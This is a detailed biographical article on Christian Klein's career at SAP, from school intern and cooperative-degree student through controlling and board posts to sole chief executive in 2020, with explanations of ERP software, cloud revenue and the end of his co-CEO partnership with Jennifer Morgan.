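# Christian Klein's career at SAP, from student trainee to chief executive

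## SAP, the cooperative degree in Mannheim and Klein's student years, 1995 to 2002

Christian Klein (born 1980) is the chief executive of SAP, the German company whose software large firms use to run their finances, purchasing, production and personnel. He also chairs the Executive Board, which manages the company, and his current term runs until 2030, according to his official SAP biography, *Christian Klein*. He has worked there his whole career, starting as a student in 1999.

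### What SAP sells

Five former IBM employees founded SAP in Weinheim, near Mannheim, on 1 April 1972. They wanted to write one standard program that any business could use and that would process data immediately instead of overnight. Some industry veterans thought they were mad, the founder Dietmar Hopp recalled in *50 Jahre SAP* (2022), an anniversary supplement from the regional newspaper Rhein-Neckar-Zeitung. The prevailing view was that companies worked too differently for standard software. The founders had no computers of their own and mostly used their customers' machines. One of these customers was the chemical company ICI in Östringen, the town where Klein later went to school. Fifty years later, SAP had its headquarters in Walldorf, south of Heidelberg, with about 107,400 employees and 400,000 customers.

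SAP's main product is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which records and connects a company's finance, purchasing, production, sales and staff data. Suppose a valve maker receives an order for 200 valves at 50 euros each. A salesperson enters the order only once. The software checks the stock record, reserves the 150 valves in stock and sends production an order for 50 more. When the warehouse records the shipment, the software lowers the stock count by 200 and subtracts the valves' cost, say 30 euros each, from the value of stock in the accounts. The invoice adds 10,000 euros to revenue and to what the customer owes, and the customer's payment clears the debt. The Rhein-Neckar-Zeitung explained that when each department keeps its own database, staff struggle to get at one another's figures, and duplicate records take up storage and make errors more likely. SAP called its earlier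 ERP generations R/2 and R/3, and the current one is S/4HANA.

Customers can get such software in two ways. With on-premise software, the customer buys a licence, installs the program in its own data centre and decides when to upgrade. Many customers also rewrote parts of the program. Klein told the Associated Press in *Insider Q&A* (2022) that these changes could run into the thousands, until nobody knew what the standard version had been. With cloud software, the customer pays a subscription to use a program on remote servers over the internet, and the supplier keeps it up to date. A licence brings SAP a large sum once, while a subscription brings in smaller sums year after year. Moving customers from on-premise to cloud software became Klein's main task as chief executive.

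The term "controlling" recurs throughout Klein's career. In German business usage, it means internal planning, budgeting, cost analysis and performance reporting. Financial accounting records the valve maker's 10,000 euros of revenue for owners and tax authorities, while a controller works for the management. The controller would compare the 4,000 euros left after the cost of the valves with the budget and try to explain any gap. Controllers have little authority over other departments, but they see those departments' figures early.

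### The two boards

Companies like SAP have two boards. The Executive Board, led by the chief executive, runs the business. The Supervisory Board, whose members represent shareholders and employees, appoints and oversees the Executive Board. In Fortune's *A key lesson for leaders from SAP's CEO* (2024), a podcast interview, Klein described the chief executive's role as a juggling act in which he has to propose a strategy and make the company succeed while both shareholders and employees watch.

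Thomas Saueressig's departure in late 2026 followed these rules. SAP (2026) announced on 17 November that Saueressig, the Executive Board member responsible for customers, had told the Supervisory Board he wanted to leave for a post elsewhere. The Supervisory Board then began choosing his successor. Emmanuel Raptopoulos, who already oversaw several of SAP's sales regions, was to take over the work in the meantime. Klein leads the Executive Board, but the Supervisory Board formally chooses its members.

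In May 2024 the Supervisory Board extended Klein's contract from 2025 to April 2028 and changed his title from spokesman to chairman of the Executive Board, according to E3 Magazine's *Christian Klein Is Here to Stay* (2024). His present biography gives a later date, which implies another extension since then. Klein told Fortune that the chairman's title helps because someone has to be able to decide once the team has finished discussing. American readers may misread the title, because a chairman in the United States usually heads the board that oversees the chief executive. At SAP that role belongs to the chair of the Supervisory Board, a position that co-founder Hasso Plattner took over in 2003 and still held in 2022.

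### The cooperative degree

Klein entered SAP through a cooperative degree, which alternates periods of study with paid work at a partner company. He studied at the Berufsakademie (University of Cooperative Education) in Mannheim. In 2009, well after he had left, it became a campus of the Baden-Württemberg Cooperative State University (DHBW), which is why accounts of his life give his college different names. The Berufsakademie opened in Mannheim and Stuttgart on 1 October 1974 (DHBW Mannheim, *Amtliche Jahresinformation Duale Partner*, 2024) and began with 164 students (DHBW Mannheim, *Jahresbericht 2023 2024*, 2025). By 1989 it had more than 10,000 students and over 4,000 partner companies (Schindler, *DHBW 40 years of experience in dual studies and a digital perspective*, 2017).

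The partner company decides how many study places to offer and recruits students for them, tasks that a university admissions office handles elsewhere. In DHBW Mannheim's *Amtliche Jahresinformation Duale Partner 2023* (2023), a letter to these companies, the rector Georg Nagler urged them to start finding places and students for the next year as early as possible. The campus also runs an online platform where companies advertise free places and search for applicants.

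The company also pays the student. *Informatik Start 2026 Standort Walldorf (STAR)* lists SAP's monthly pay for a computer science degree starting in September 2026 as 1,360 euros in the first year, 1,510 in the second and 1,660 in the third. In the second year the student picks one of six specialisations, which shapes the work periods and SAP's internal training but not the university's teaching. Klein studied a different subject a generation earlier, so these terms show how the arrangement works but not what he earned.

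In Stratechery's *An Interview with SAP CEO Christian Klein About Enterprise AI* (May 2025), Klein said that students in the programme he attended work in one SAP department for four or five months, return to the university, and later move to another department. Computer science students do engineering work, and business students go to corporate functions, sales and marketing, or consulting. Klein said SAP has since taken the model to the United States and India.

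Klein studied international business administration and left with a diploma, a German degree that the bachelor's has since largely replaced. The Rhein-Neckar-Zeitung says he studied business administration (*Betriebswirtschaftslehre*). The two descriptions are compatible, because DHBW Mannheim's graduation programme, *Night of the Graduates 2023* (2023), lists International Business as a branch of business administration, alongside banking, retail and industry. Accounting and controlling had a separate course in another group. If the college grouped its courses the same way in 1999, Klein took the broader course and learned controlling mostly on the job.

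Little is recorded about the syllabus. Klein told Stratechery that he had law courses and "many other things", but that business administration held his interest, especially how manufacturers and retailers run and change. He mentioned supply chains, finance and analytics to Fortune, and admitted that he had not always had the best grades.

### Monitors in 1995, a student contract in 1999

Sources give two dates for Klein's start at SAP, and the earlier one refers to a school internship. German schools commonly have pupils find a placement of one to three weeks with a local employer, and Klein, who grew up nearby, went to SAP at 15. He worked in the cellar for the IT department, carrying heavy tube monitors to people who needed a new one. Hogg (2025), in *Europe's most valuable boss?*, adds that Klein tested the monitors and found that one in ten did not work. Klein turned 15 in May 1995,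 so the placement took place that year or in the first months of 1996.

The later date is 1999, when he joined as a student. SAP gives this as the year he joined and omits the internship, as did the Rhein-Neckar-Zeitung in its short biography. Klein seems to count in roughly the same way. In November 2024 he spoke to Fortune of 24 years at SAP, which is a year short if he counts from 1999 and about five years short if he counts from the internship.

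Press accounts often confuse Klein's school internship at SAP with his later cooperative degree. In 2022 the Associated Press asked him what SAP was like when he first visited in 1999. He answered by describing the school internship and didn't correct the year, so a reader would conclude that he was carrying monitors at 18 or 19. Stratechery introduced him as having started work at SAP "as a 15 year-old student", which is true of the internship but blurs the distinction between it and the degree. Hogg calls him a summer intern, while Klein describes a placement during school time. These discrepancies don't change the outline of his early career. SAP still treats school internships and cooperative degrees as separate offers and has advertised them side by side on its job site.

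Klein is the only source for the internship. He has told the story consistently since at least 2022, and it is plausible for a boy from that area. But the age of 15 and the detail about faulty monitors come from interviews he gave some thirty years later, when his rise from the cellar to chief executive had become a good story for the company too. The date of 1999 is better supported, although the newspaper may have taken it from SAP.

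### Work as a student

Between 1999 and about 2002 Klein alternated between Mannheim and SAP's departments. He has described two of the placements, including one in financial accounting, where he made entries in the general ledger, the central record of a company's transactions by account. He told Stratechery that he could apply what he had learned at the university there, and that he was fascinated to see how the finance data connected with payroll in the personnel department. The work was clerical, but he did it in SAP's own system, as a user of the company's software.

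For the other placement, he spent four months in marketing in the United States. He told Fortune in late 2024 that he had been in New York as a student and that it was a new world for someone from Heidelberg. He still had friends in Hoboken, New Jersey, whom he had met 23 years before, so the stay was probably in 2001.

Klein says the main benefit of these years was getting to know SAP and its people. By the end of the degree he understood how the company worked and knew people in several departments, and they knew him, which made it easier to start his first real job. He also told Fortune that the network still helps him as chief executive, because he knows experts in many parts of the company whom he can ask for help with a problem or for an honest opinion. He was speaking partly with hindsight, and he was recommending a programme that SAP runs and is extending abroad. The practical advantage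 is still plausible, because a graduate from outside would have had to learn the systems and get to know the people at the same time.

Klein is the only source for the ledger entries and the American placement. The official biography covers the student years in one sentence, and the Rhein-Neckar-Zeitung confirms the college and the year but no placements. DHBW Mannheim invited him to give the keynote at its graduation ceremony in November 2023, but the programme listed him only as SAP's chief executive and a member of its Executive Board, without mentioning that he had studied there. The omission gives little reason to doubt that he did, since a printed programme normally gives a speaker's office, and SAP and the newspaper agree that he studied in Mannheim.

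The end of the student period is the least certain date. Clay's *Who is the CEO of SAP?* (2024), a page from a software vendor, dates it to February 2002 and says he moved straight into controlling for SAP's customer support. But the page lists every post as starting in February, even the co-chief executive's job he took up in October 2019, so its months are unreliable and its years need corroboration. Klein told Stratechery that he started his job at 21, which would put it between May 2001 and May 2002. A three-year course from the autumn of 1999 would have ended in the autumn of 2002, when he was already 22. He may have started work before finishing the degree, or misremembered his age by a few months, but 2002 remains the best estimate for his first regular post.

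## From controlling to the Executive Board, 2002 to 2019

Klein's jobs before 2016 are the least documented part of his career, and most of the detail comes from two career summaries. Bühler, a Swiss maker of food-processing machinery, published a profile of SAP's chief executive for an event in 2022. It names his units in order and dates a few of the posts. An online directory's entry for SAP lists his jobs year by year. A program evidently compiled the entry, since it gives his employer as Sapura Energy, a Malaysian oil-services company. But it also contains a summary in the first person, so the program may have copied a profile that Klein wrote himself, and the job titles are too particular to be guesses. For the years up to 2016 it has this sequence:

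| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Business unit controlling, Active Global Support |
| 2004–2005 | Controller, Global Service & Support Operations |
| 2005–2008 | Senior controller, Global Service & Support finance team |
| 2008–2011 | "CCO Services and COO" |
| 2011–2012 | "CCO Products & Solutions" |
| 2012–2013 | Chief financial officer, SAP Cloud and SuccessFactors |
| 2013–2015 | Head of corporate controlling |
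| 2015–2016 | Chief controlling officer, head of global controlling |

"CCO" probably stands for chief controlling officer, in these two cases of a single unit.

### Support, services and products

Klein told Stratechery that Active Global Support, where he began, helped customers who had trouble with SAP's systems. The unit also had a large and fairly steady income to plan. A company that bought an on-premise licence usually also signed a support contract, and paid every year for help and future updates. In its *Form 20-F* for 2012, the annual report it files with the American securities regulator, SAP listed several grades of contract, from Standard Support up to MaxAttention, its closest form of cooperation with a customer. It also warned investors that customers might cancel their contracts or decline to renew them. A controller in support would have had to track renewals and the cost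 of the staff who solved customers' problems, so Klein was dealing with recurring fees ten years before he worked in a cloud company.

By 2008, if the directory is right, he was both head of controlling and chief operating officer for the services organisation. The Bühler profile lists this part of his career as Services Operations. SAP's services were mainly consulting, which involved planning and installing the software at customers' sites, and training, which reached more than 500,000 people a year around 2012.

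Services have a much lower gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, than licences and support. According to SAP's *Form 20-F* for 2017, SAP kept 87 euros of every 100 euros of licence and support revenue, but only 23.50 euros in services, because it has to pay a consultant for every hour sold. These figures are from after Klein's time there, but the gap is wide enough to explain why services needed close controlling.

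In his 2011 product post, Klein probably handled planning and budgets for software developers rather than writing software himself. This helps to explain his remark to Stratechery that he moved from support "to development, to finance". In 2019 the analyst firm Constellation Research described his background as finance and support operations, and found it remarkable that he had none in product development.

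### SuccessFactors

SuccessFactors, a company in San Mateo, California, sold cloud software for personnel management. SAP bought it because SAP's own cloud business was weak. eWeek wrote then that SAP had struggled with its strategy for cloud applications for several years. SuccessFactors, by contrast, had 15 million users and had increased its revenue by 59 per cent in the first nine months of 2011, according to ITPro's *SAP splashes £2.18bn on SuccessFactors*. Robertson (2011), in *SAP to pay $3.4B for SuccessFactors*, treated the purchase as the latest move in SAP's rivalry with the American software company Oracle. SAP also wanted SuccessFactors' management. IT Jungle (2011) reported that the founder, Lars Dalgaard, was to lead SAP's whole cloud business and join its Executive Board, while SuccessFactors remained an independent company.

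On 3 December 2011 SAP (2011) announced a cash offer of 40 dollars a share, 52 per cent above the previous day's closing price, for a total of about 3.4 billion dollars. SAP planned to pay from its own cash and a loan of one billion euros, and expected the purchase to reduce its earnings per share slightly in 2012.

By 15 February 2012 shareholders had tendered about 95.5 per cent of SuccessFactors' stock, according to Salon's *SAP Completes Tender Offer For SuccessFactors* (2012). The one remaining obstacle was an investigation by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign takeovers for national security risks. The committee had opened it in January and had not finished, according to CRN's *SAP Completes SuccessFactors Stock Purchase While Government Inquiry Continues*. Mergr's *SAP Acquires SuccessFactors*, an entry in a deal database, dates the acquisition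 to 22 February 2012. The database is a weak source for the exact day, but SAP's filing for 2012 also includes SuccessFactors among that year's acquisitions.

Sources disagree about when Klein was chief financial officer of SAP SuccessFactors. The Bühler profile gives 2011 and 2012, and the directory gives 2012 and 2013. The directory's dates are better, because SAP's purchase of the company had not closed in 2011. Klein cannot have held the job that year, although he may have worked on the purchase in December. The job title in the directory also includes SAP's other cloud business, which fits the company's plan to put all its cloud business under Dalgaard.

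Klein moved to the United States for the job. He told Stratechery that it gave him a good insight into how to run an "end-to-end SaaS business" (software as a service, or cloud software). He did not elaborate, but one difference for a finance chief was when revenue was recorded. According to its 2012 filing, SAP spread subscription revenue over the life of the contract, typically one to three years. If a customer signed up on 1 July 2012 for three years at a total price of 300,000 euros, SAP would record 50,000 euros of revenue in 2012, 100,000 in each of the next two years and 50,000 in 2015. With an on-premise licence at the same price, it would generally have recorded the whole amount in 2012.

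Most of a cloud company's revenue in any quarter therefore comes from contracts it signed earlier. If sales collapse, the accounts still look healthy for some time, so a controller who watches only revenue will notice late. Customers have no obligation to renew. In the example, the 300,000 euros are worth much more to SAP if the customer stays for a second term, which depends on how well the software and support work during the first.

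### Group controlling and the targets for 2020

Klein then moved to controlling for the whole group. SAP's *Form 20-F* for 2018 describes how planning worked there a few years later. SAP starts from its long-term strategy and estimates where growth and profit will come from. It divides the resulting financial plan by product type, such as on-premise or cloud, and by function, such as development or sales. Then it allocates the planned revenue and costs to each Executive Board member's area. Whoever runs this process knows every board member's budget and how far each has kept to it.

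The date Klein became chief controlling officer is uncertain. Bühler's profile gives 2014, while the directory lists him as head of corporate controlling from 2013 and chief controlling officer from 2015. SAP's annual filings do not help, because they describe only board members' careers, and Klein's entry goes straight from his arrival in 1999 to his board seat. He may have received the new title while doing much the same job. The directory's dates for SuccessFactors are more plausible, which is a slight reason to prefer 2015.

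Klein held the title by the spring of 2016 at the latest, when SAP appointed him, at 35, chief operating officer with effect from 1 April. The post gave him the authority to change business processes as well as assess their cost. His task was to improve them from end to end, with highly automated IT behind them. He also kept responsibility for group controlling and oversaw the growth and profitability strategy for 2015 to 2020. From 1 May the new chief information officer, Thomas Saueressig, reported to him. At 31, Saueressig was the youngest chief information officer at any company in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Like Klein, he had studied at the Berufsakademie in Mannheim.

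The strategy he oversaw was demanding. In its filing for 2017, SAP confirmed these targets for 2020, on an adjusted basis that leaves out items such as share-based pay:

| | 2017 result | 2020 target |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | €3.77 billion | €8.0–8.5 billion |
| Total revenue | €23.46 billion | €28–29 billion |
| Operating profit | €6.77 billion | €8.5–9.0 billion |

SAP had to more than double its cloud revenue in three years while raising profit by a quarter to a third. These aims conflicted because cloud software was less profitable. In 2017 the gross margin was 87 per cent for licences and support, 57 per cent for the public cloud, where many customers share one system, and only 6 per cent for the private cloud, where each has its own. Every 100 euros of spending that a customer moved from on-premise to the public cloud therefore cut SAP's gross profit by 30 euros. SAP could only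 meet both targets if it made the cloud much cheaper to run, but it now expected to reach its 2020 goal of a public-cloud margin of about 80 per cent one or two years late.

### SAP's own ERP system

As chief operating officer, Klein was responsible for SAP's IT, and the company ran its business on its own products. He told Stratechery in 2025 that he found a heavily customised, very complex ERP system that was extremely hard to upgrade. He said it served SAP's needs very well but was eight years behind the latest release.

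A company gets into this position gradually. Suppose the valve maker wants a manager to approve every discount above 10 per cent. The standard software has no such step, so a programmer writes one that looks up the customer's details in a certain table. The next release stores those details somewhere else. If the valve maker installs it, the approval step stops working until someone finds the fault, rewrites the code and tests it.

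One such addition is a day's work, but a thousand of them make the upgrade a long and expensive project. Because the old system still runs well, the managers put the upgrade off. When they reconsider it two years later, the standard has changed further and their programmers have written more code. In the meantime, the company cannot use the new functions that the upgrades include.

Like many of its customers, SAP had not kept its own software up to date, even though its salespeople were urging customers to adopt S/4HANA. If Klein was counting from his appointment in 2016, SAP's system dated from about 2008, long before S/4HANA came out in 2015. Klein said he also needed a different system because a cloud company sells, writes software and looks after customers differently. More broadly, he concluded that SAP's existing business, though highly profitable, would lose out to specialised cloud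 competitors if customers had to go on spending hundreds of millions on upgrades.

The story deserves some caution. Klein told it nine years after the event, when his main task as chief executive was to persuade customers to give up this kind of system, and he named neither the release nor the cost of replacing it. "Eight years" may well be a round figure. But the story is more credible for being an awkward admission about SAP's own product, and the company's announcements from 2017 mention a programme to simplify and modernise its core processes.

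### A seat on the Executive Board

Klein was chief operating officer before he had a seat on the Executive Board. SAP (2017) announced on 12 October 2017 that he would join the board on 1 January 2018, aged 37, and remain chief operating officer. *SAP Chief Operating Officer Christian Klein to Join Executive Board* (Amaral Rohter, 2017), published the same day, gives the same start date, and SAP's filing for 2017 confirms it. Some profiles date his membership to 2016, presumably on the assumption that a chief operating officer always sits on the board.

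SAP created a new board area for Klein, Global Business Operations. The job was largely his existing work, with more authority over his colleagues' departments. He was to build up the IT organisation, bring the board areas closer together, and simplify SAP's core processes to suit a cloud company. In the announcement, Hasso Plattner, who chaired the Supervisory Board, said that Klein knew SAP very well and, despite his youth, had the background to make the organisation faster and more efficient. Plattner also saw the appointment as evidence that SAP spots young talent in its own ranks early.

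The qualities praised in a press release about an appointment are informative, even though such praise is routine. Plattner spoke about Klein's knowledge of the company's inner workings and did not mention products or sales. Klein argued that customers would benefit from what SAP learned by changing its own operations, and he later made a similar argument from the ERP example.

SAP's filing for 2017 listed his duties as process simplification, IT services, and "portfolio & pricing". Pricing brought him closer to customers than his earlier posts had. The list no longer includes controlling, and the directory shows his controlling title ending in 2017, so he seems to have given up that role when he joined the board. He was the board's youngest member by nine years. His first term ran until 2020.

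### S/4HANA and the Intelligent Enterprise Group

A year later Klein took over S/4HANA, SAP's main product. SAP (2018) announced on 25 October 2018 that he would be responsible for it from 1 January 2019. Until then Bernd Leukert had led the development of SAP's products and technology. A new board member, Jürgen Müller, took over the technology on which the applications run. Leukert was to move to the services business, but he left the board and the company on 20 February 2019 by mutual agreement with the Supervisory Board.

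This change also explains an error in Klein's official biography, which merges his first board post with the larger one that replaced it. SAP now states that he joined the board in 2018 as head of the Intelligent Enterprise Group. But the 2017 announcement and the filing for that year both list his area as Global Business Operations, and SAP still called him head of that area in October 2018. The Intelligent Enterprise Group first appears as his area in SAP's filing for 2018, which dates from after Leukert's departure. SAP must therefore have formed the group between late October 2018 and early 2019, most probably on 1 January, when Klein took over S/4HANA.

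The new group had a much broader scope, making Klein responsible for developing and delivering SAP's core applications worldwide and for cloud infrastructure, in addition to IT services and business operations. The applications included S/4HANA, supply chain software and industry-specific software.

An analyst at Constellation Research was doubtful about the arrangement and thought Leukert had left largely because SAP had put too few people and too little money into S/4HANA. The product was supposed to become a complete, integrated suite, as R/3 had been, but the analyst expected it to establish itself as a finance system and considered the rest unproven. The analyst also disliked the division of product development among three board members: Klein, Müller and Robert Enslin, who ran the cloud companies SAP had bought. If a customer wanted a purchasing function that used machine learning and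 passed its results to the finance system, Enslin's people would have to build it, Müller's would supply the machine learning, and Klein's would connect it to finance, each with their own priorities and budgets.

The same analyst thought Klein might become chief financial officer, because of his time at SuccessFactors, or even the next chief executive, because S/4HANA would give him product experience. The analyst expected neither for another two or three years. Klein became co-chief executive in October 2019, after barely nine months in charge of S/4HANA, and soon handed over responsibility for the product. SAP (2019) announced on 24 October that Saueressig, who already led product engineering, would join the Executive Board on 1 November with responsibility for S/4HANA, supply chain software and industry versions.

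## Co-chief executive with Jennifer Morgan, then sole chief executive, October 2019 to April 2020

### McDermott's departure

Klein and Jennifer Morgan succeeded Bill McDermott, an American who had joined SAP in 2002 to run its North American business and had been chief executive since 2010, at first with a co-chief executive. Business Insider mistakenly gave his whole 17 years at SAP as his time in the post. SAP (2019) announced that McDermott had decided not to renew his contract and that Morgan and Klein would take over immediately, with the Supervisory Board's approval. McDermott stayed as an adviser until the end of the year.

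Sources date the change to 10 or 11 October 2019, and both dates are right because SAP published the news at 00:44 on 11 October in Germany, when it was early evening on 10 October in New York. Klein's official biography uses 11 October, while American trade sites such as Light Reading use 10 October (*SAP CEO McDermott Steps Down, Morgan & Klein Named Co-CEOs*, 2019).

SAP presented the appointments as carrying out a long-term succession plan. Hasso Plattner, the chairman of the Supervisory Board, said that he and McDermott had decided more than a year earlier to give Morgan and Klein bigger jobs to prepare them to lead the company. That account fits SAP's announcement in October 2018 that Klein would take over S/4HANA. But Morgan told Business Insider that neither of them was really expecting the call when it came.

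McDermott's reasons for leaving are less clear. He said he went on his own terms and not under pressure from Elliott Management, an activist investor with a stake of about 1 per cent, according to a Reuters report cited by ChannelE2E (2019). Plattner later said that McDermott had received a more lucrative offer with less complexity. In a harsher account, which E3 Magazine presented as opinion, McDermott hinted that he might not stay much longer and Plattner promptly removed him from all his positions. The three accounts are compatible if McDermott wanted to go and Plattner chose the date. Poor results were not the reason, since on the day his departure was announced SAP reported that quarterly revenue had grown 13 per cent to 6.79 billion euros and new cloud bookings 38 per cent, according to CRN's *SAP CEO Bill McDermott Resigns; Morgan, Klein Named As Co-CEOs*.

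### Six cloud businesses

McDermott had built SAP's cloud business largely by buying other companies. By 2019 it consisted of six units:

- SuccessFactors, for personnel management
- Ariba, for purchasing
- Concur, for travel expenses
- Fieldglass, for managing temporary and contract workers
- Qualtrics, for surveys of customers and employees, which cost 8 billion dollars
- SAP Customer Experience, for sales and customer service

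SuccessFactors, Concur and SAP's ERP system worked poorly together. Suppose a valve maker hires an engineer and enters her department and manager in SuccessFactors. When she submits a hotel bill, Concur needs her manager's name to route it for approval, and the ERP system needs her department to charge the right budget. If she changes department and only SuccessFactors is updated, the bill goes to her old manager and the cost to her old department. The valve maker then has to pay someone to connect the three systems or correct the entries by hand.

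Plattner described the problem in a May 2020 interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, *SAP's Chief Supervisor Settles a Score with Ex-CEO Bill McDermott*. He said that SAP had bought some companies only because they had a nicer user interface, and that McDermott had let them run themselves, much as American states do. Some had such high growth targets that they had no energy left to integrate with the rest of the group. Plattner estimated that SAP had lost a year and a half to two years of technical progress. He was inconsistent about how much work remained, saying at one point that integration was still not fully working and at another that it was almost complete.

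*CEO Departure Gives SAP The Chance To Refocus On Customer Priorities*, a commentary by the analyst firm Forrester, listed other customer complaints about value for money, pricing policies and a culture that some found too focused on sales. It rated the success of both the cloud business and S/4HANA as mixed.

The Executive Board had also lost two members that year. Robert Enslin, who ran the cloud businesses, left in April 2019, two months after Bernd Leukert. SAP said Leukert left by mutual agreement, but Plattner told Handelsblatt that Leukert left because McDermott said he had to. Plattner also said that the cloud version of S/4HANA had not been making progress.

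### Morgan and Klein

Morgan had taken over the six cloud businesses when Enslin left. Before that she had spent most of her career in sales, and as president for the Americas and Asia she was responsible for regions with more than 43,000 employees, according to exechange (2020), a service that tracks management changes.

| | Jennifer Morgan | Christian Klein |
|---|---|---|
| Age in April 2020 | 48 | 39 |
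| Joined SAP | 2004, after Accenture and Siebel Systems | 1999, as a student |
| Worked from | The United States | Walldorf |
| Earlier posts at SAP | Public-sector business, North America, then the Americas and Asia | Controlling, finance |
| Joined Executive Board | 2017 | 2018 |
| Post until October 2019 | President, Cloud Business Group | Chief operating officer, also in charge of S/4HANA |

SAP did not say in its announcement how Klein and Morgan would divide the work. In *Returning to a co-CEO structure completes the executive refresh* (2019), the analyst firm TBR described the two as well matched by geography and function. When SAP presented its annual results in January 2020, Klein covered S/4HANA, the integration of the acquired cloud businesses and industry-specific software, while Morgan spoke about where SAP could improve and grow, according to the slides for SAP's *Fourth-Quarter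 and Full-Year 2019 Preliminary Results Release* (2020). Klein was therefore already presenting plans for businesses that Morgan had run until October.

Klein and Morgan also shared some of the work. In November 2019 they told investors they would review the whole company and decide what to stop, fix, expand or develop. Morgan promised a single set of priorities for everyone, according to *Key Takeaways from 2019 SAP Capital Markets Day* (2019), a report by ASUG, the American association of SAP users.

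The review led to a reorganisation in February 2020. SAP put sales and services under Adaire Fox-Martin and product development under Thomas Saueressig. It broke up most of the Cloud Business Group, which Morgan had led, and moved those teams into the new areas. The exceptions were Qualtrics, large parts of Concur and some of the customer software teams. Two more board members, Stefan Ries and Michael Kleinemeier, agreed to leave. Both chief executives endorsed the plan, and Morgan said it would let SAP present itself credibly as "ONE SAP".

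Plattner called the joint model "time-tested at SAP", and the company had used it three times before. He had shared the post with Henning Kagermann from 1998 to 2003. From 2008 until his retirement in 2009, Kagermann shared it with Léo Apotheker, and McDermott shared it with Jim Hagemann Snabe from 2010 to 2014. Each time one partner left and the other carried on alone, so the arrangement had served to hand over power as much as to divide the work.

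### The announcement of 20 April 2020

Klein and Morgan, SAP's fourth pair of co-chief executives, led the company together for six months. SAP (2020) announced that Klein would continue as sole chief executive, and that Morgan and the Supervisory Board had agreed that she would leave on 30 April. The company said it was making the change "earlier than planned" because an unprecedented crisis required swift action and a very clear leadership structure. Morgan said in the same release that it was the right time to move to a single chief executive.

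SAP's mandatory disclosure to investors is timed at 23:53 on 20 April, so many newspapers dated the change to 21 April. Morgan stepped down as co-chief executive immediately and left the company ten days later. Klein has therefore been sole chief executive since 20 April, the date given in his official biography.

Morgan's departure was unusually quick. When Snabe gave up the same post, SAP gave six months' notice according to Holland (2020), in *SAP Announces Jennifer Morgan's Departure, Official Q1 Numbers*, or ten months' according to TechTarget's *SAP co-CEO Morgan departs, leaving Klein to fly solo*. Snabe also moved to the Supervisory Board, whereas Morgan left SAP altogether.

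The phrase "earlier than planned" implies that SAP had always meant to return to one chief executive. Its earlier pairs of co-chief executives make that believable, but SAP did not mention such a plan in October, and Klein told reporters on 21 April that there had been no exact date for it.

### Why the partnership ended

On that call, Klein gave the pandemic as the reason. He said that he and Morgan had started with a joint agenda, according to a Bloomberg report republished by the South African news site TechCentral. By then customers were postponing orders, and on 8 April SAP had cut its 2020 revenue forecast from as much as 29.7 billion euros to between 27.8 and 28.5 billion.

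Analysts disagreed about the official reason for the decision. Andrew Bartels of Forrester told TechTarget that it was fairly plausible, because two capable people find it hard to agree on everything when a company is under stress. But Constellation Research's *SAP Co-Chief Executive Officer Christian Klein Continues as CEO, Jennifer Morgan Departs* (2020) called it a little odd, since SAP had come through both the dotcom crash and the 2008 downturn with two chief executives. Holland could not see what confusion the arrangement was causing, because Klein had just said that over 95 per cent of employees were working remotely with success. The precedents suggest that a crisis was not enough to end a partnership at SAP, and that this one had problems of its own.

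Klein confirmed as much three weeks later, in a Bloomberg interview of 14 May that also appeared on TechCentral. He said that he and Morgan had disagreed on some matters from their early days together. He called the pandemic an "accelerator" and said they were "not on the same page" about several decisions, which he declined to name. They took the impasse to the Supervisory Board, which asked him to carry on alone. This account is hard to reconcile with the joint agenda he had described in April. It also suggests that the phrase "mutually agreed" was a courtesy, as it had been for Leukert.

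Plattner gave a similar account to Handelsblatt the following week. He said that strategy discussions had been getting slower since the beginning of the year, and that once the pandemic increased the pressure, board members and employee representatives were all pestering him to act. He blamed a clash between the cultures of the acquired companies in America and the headquarters in Germany, and admitted that he had not realised in October how different they were.

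A person Bloomberg did not name called the leadership structure "disorganised and, at times, chaotic" and said that managers sometimes needed approval from both chief executives' offices. Two centres of power had formed, one around Morgan in the United States and one around Klein in Germany, and Klein benefited from his close ties to Plattner. Bloomberg used the remark about chaos in reports in April and May 2020 and in 2022, but it comes from one anonymous person. Plattner's complaint about slow discussions lends it some support.

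The best-supported explanation is therefore that Klein and Morgan disagreed before the pandemic and that the pandemic made the disagreement urgent. Klein and Plattner both said so on the record, but neither was a neutral witness, because Klein kept the job and Plattner had chosen the pair. Morgan has not given her side; she did not take part in the press call or respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment in 2020 or 2022. She went on to the investment firm Blackstone and then became chief executive of UKG, which sells personnel management and payroll software. She still held that post in May 2026, when she appeared on The Josh Bersin Company's podcast episode *Jennifer Morgan, CEO of UKG, Wants To Reinvigorate The Global Economy* (2026).

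The subject of their disagreement is also uncertain. Handelsblatt's interviewers suggested to Plattner that Morgan had defended the independence of the acquired companies. He did not confirm this and began talking about McDermott instead. In public, Morgan had supported the February reorganisation, which removed much of that independence. She may have argued for a slower or looser integration in private, but nobody has published evidence of it.

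SAP also did not explain why the Supervisory Board chose Klein. Jon Reed, an analyst at the news site Diginomica, told TechTarget that Klein was "more of a product guy" and that many of SAP's problems were with its products. Only a year earlier, Constellation Research had remarked on Klein's lack of experience in product development. E3 Magazine's *Everything remains better* (2020) put more weight on where the two executives came from. It called Morgan brilliant but described appointing a second American after McDermott as a strategic mistake, and it contrasted her with Klein, who grew up near the headquarters. In 2025, Stratechery asked Klein whether SAP had wanted someone homegrown after McDermott. Klein said that was not really the point. He said McDermott had concentrated on increasing revenue, and after all the acquisitions it was time for someone who would bring the businesses onto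 one platform.

### The first woman to lead a DAX company

Morgan had been the first woman to lead a company in the DAX, which then had 30 members. Bloomberg calculated that her tenure was the shortest of any leader of those companies. By June 2020 SAP's Executive Board consisted of four German men and Fox-Martin, who is Irish. Färbinger (2020), in *Men's Union*, a column in E3 Magazine, mocked the board as a male circle and joked that the four men could be Plattner's sons. Holland was more concerned that, for the first time in at least 12 years, no board member would be working from the United States, SAP's largest market. Klein acknowledged to Bloomberg that American employees might feel left out.

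The criticism went beyond SAP. Six women left the boards of DAX companies in the year to September 2020, according to DW's *Corporate Germany has a woman problem* (2020). Women's share of seats on those boards fell by 1.9 percentage points to 12.8 per cent, while women's share of board seats rose in the five other countries covered by the AllBright Foundation's *Germany's Special Path* (2020). Germany was also the only one of the six where none of the 30 largest listed companies had a female chief executive. But the foundation, which campaigns for more women in management, named SAP as one of two DAX companies whose boards were about to be one-third women.

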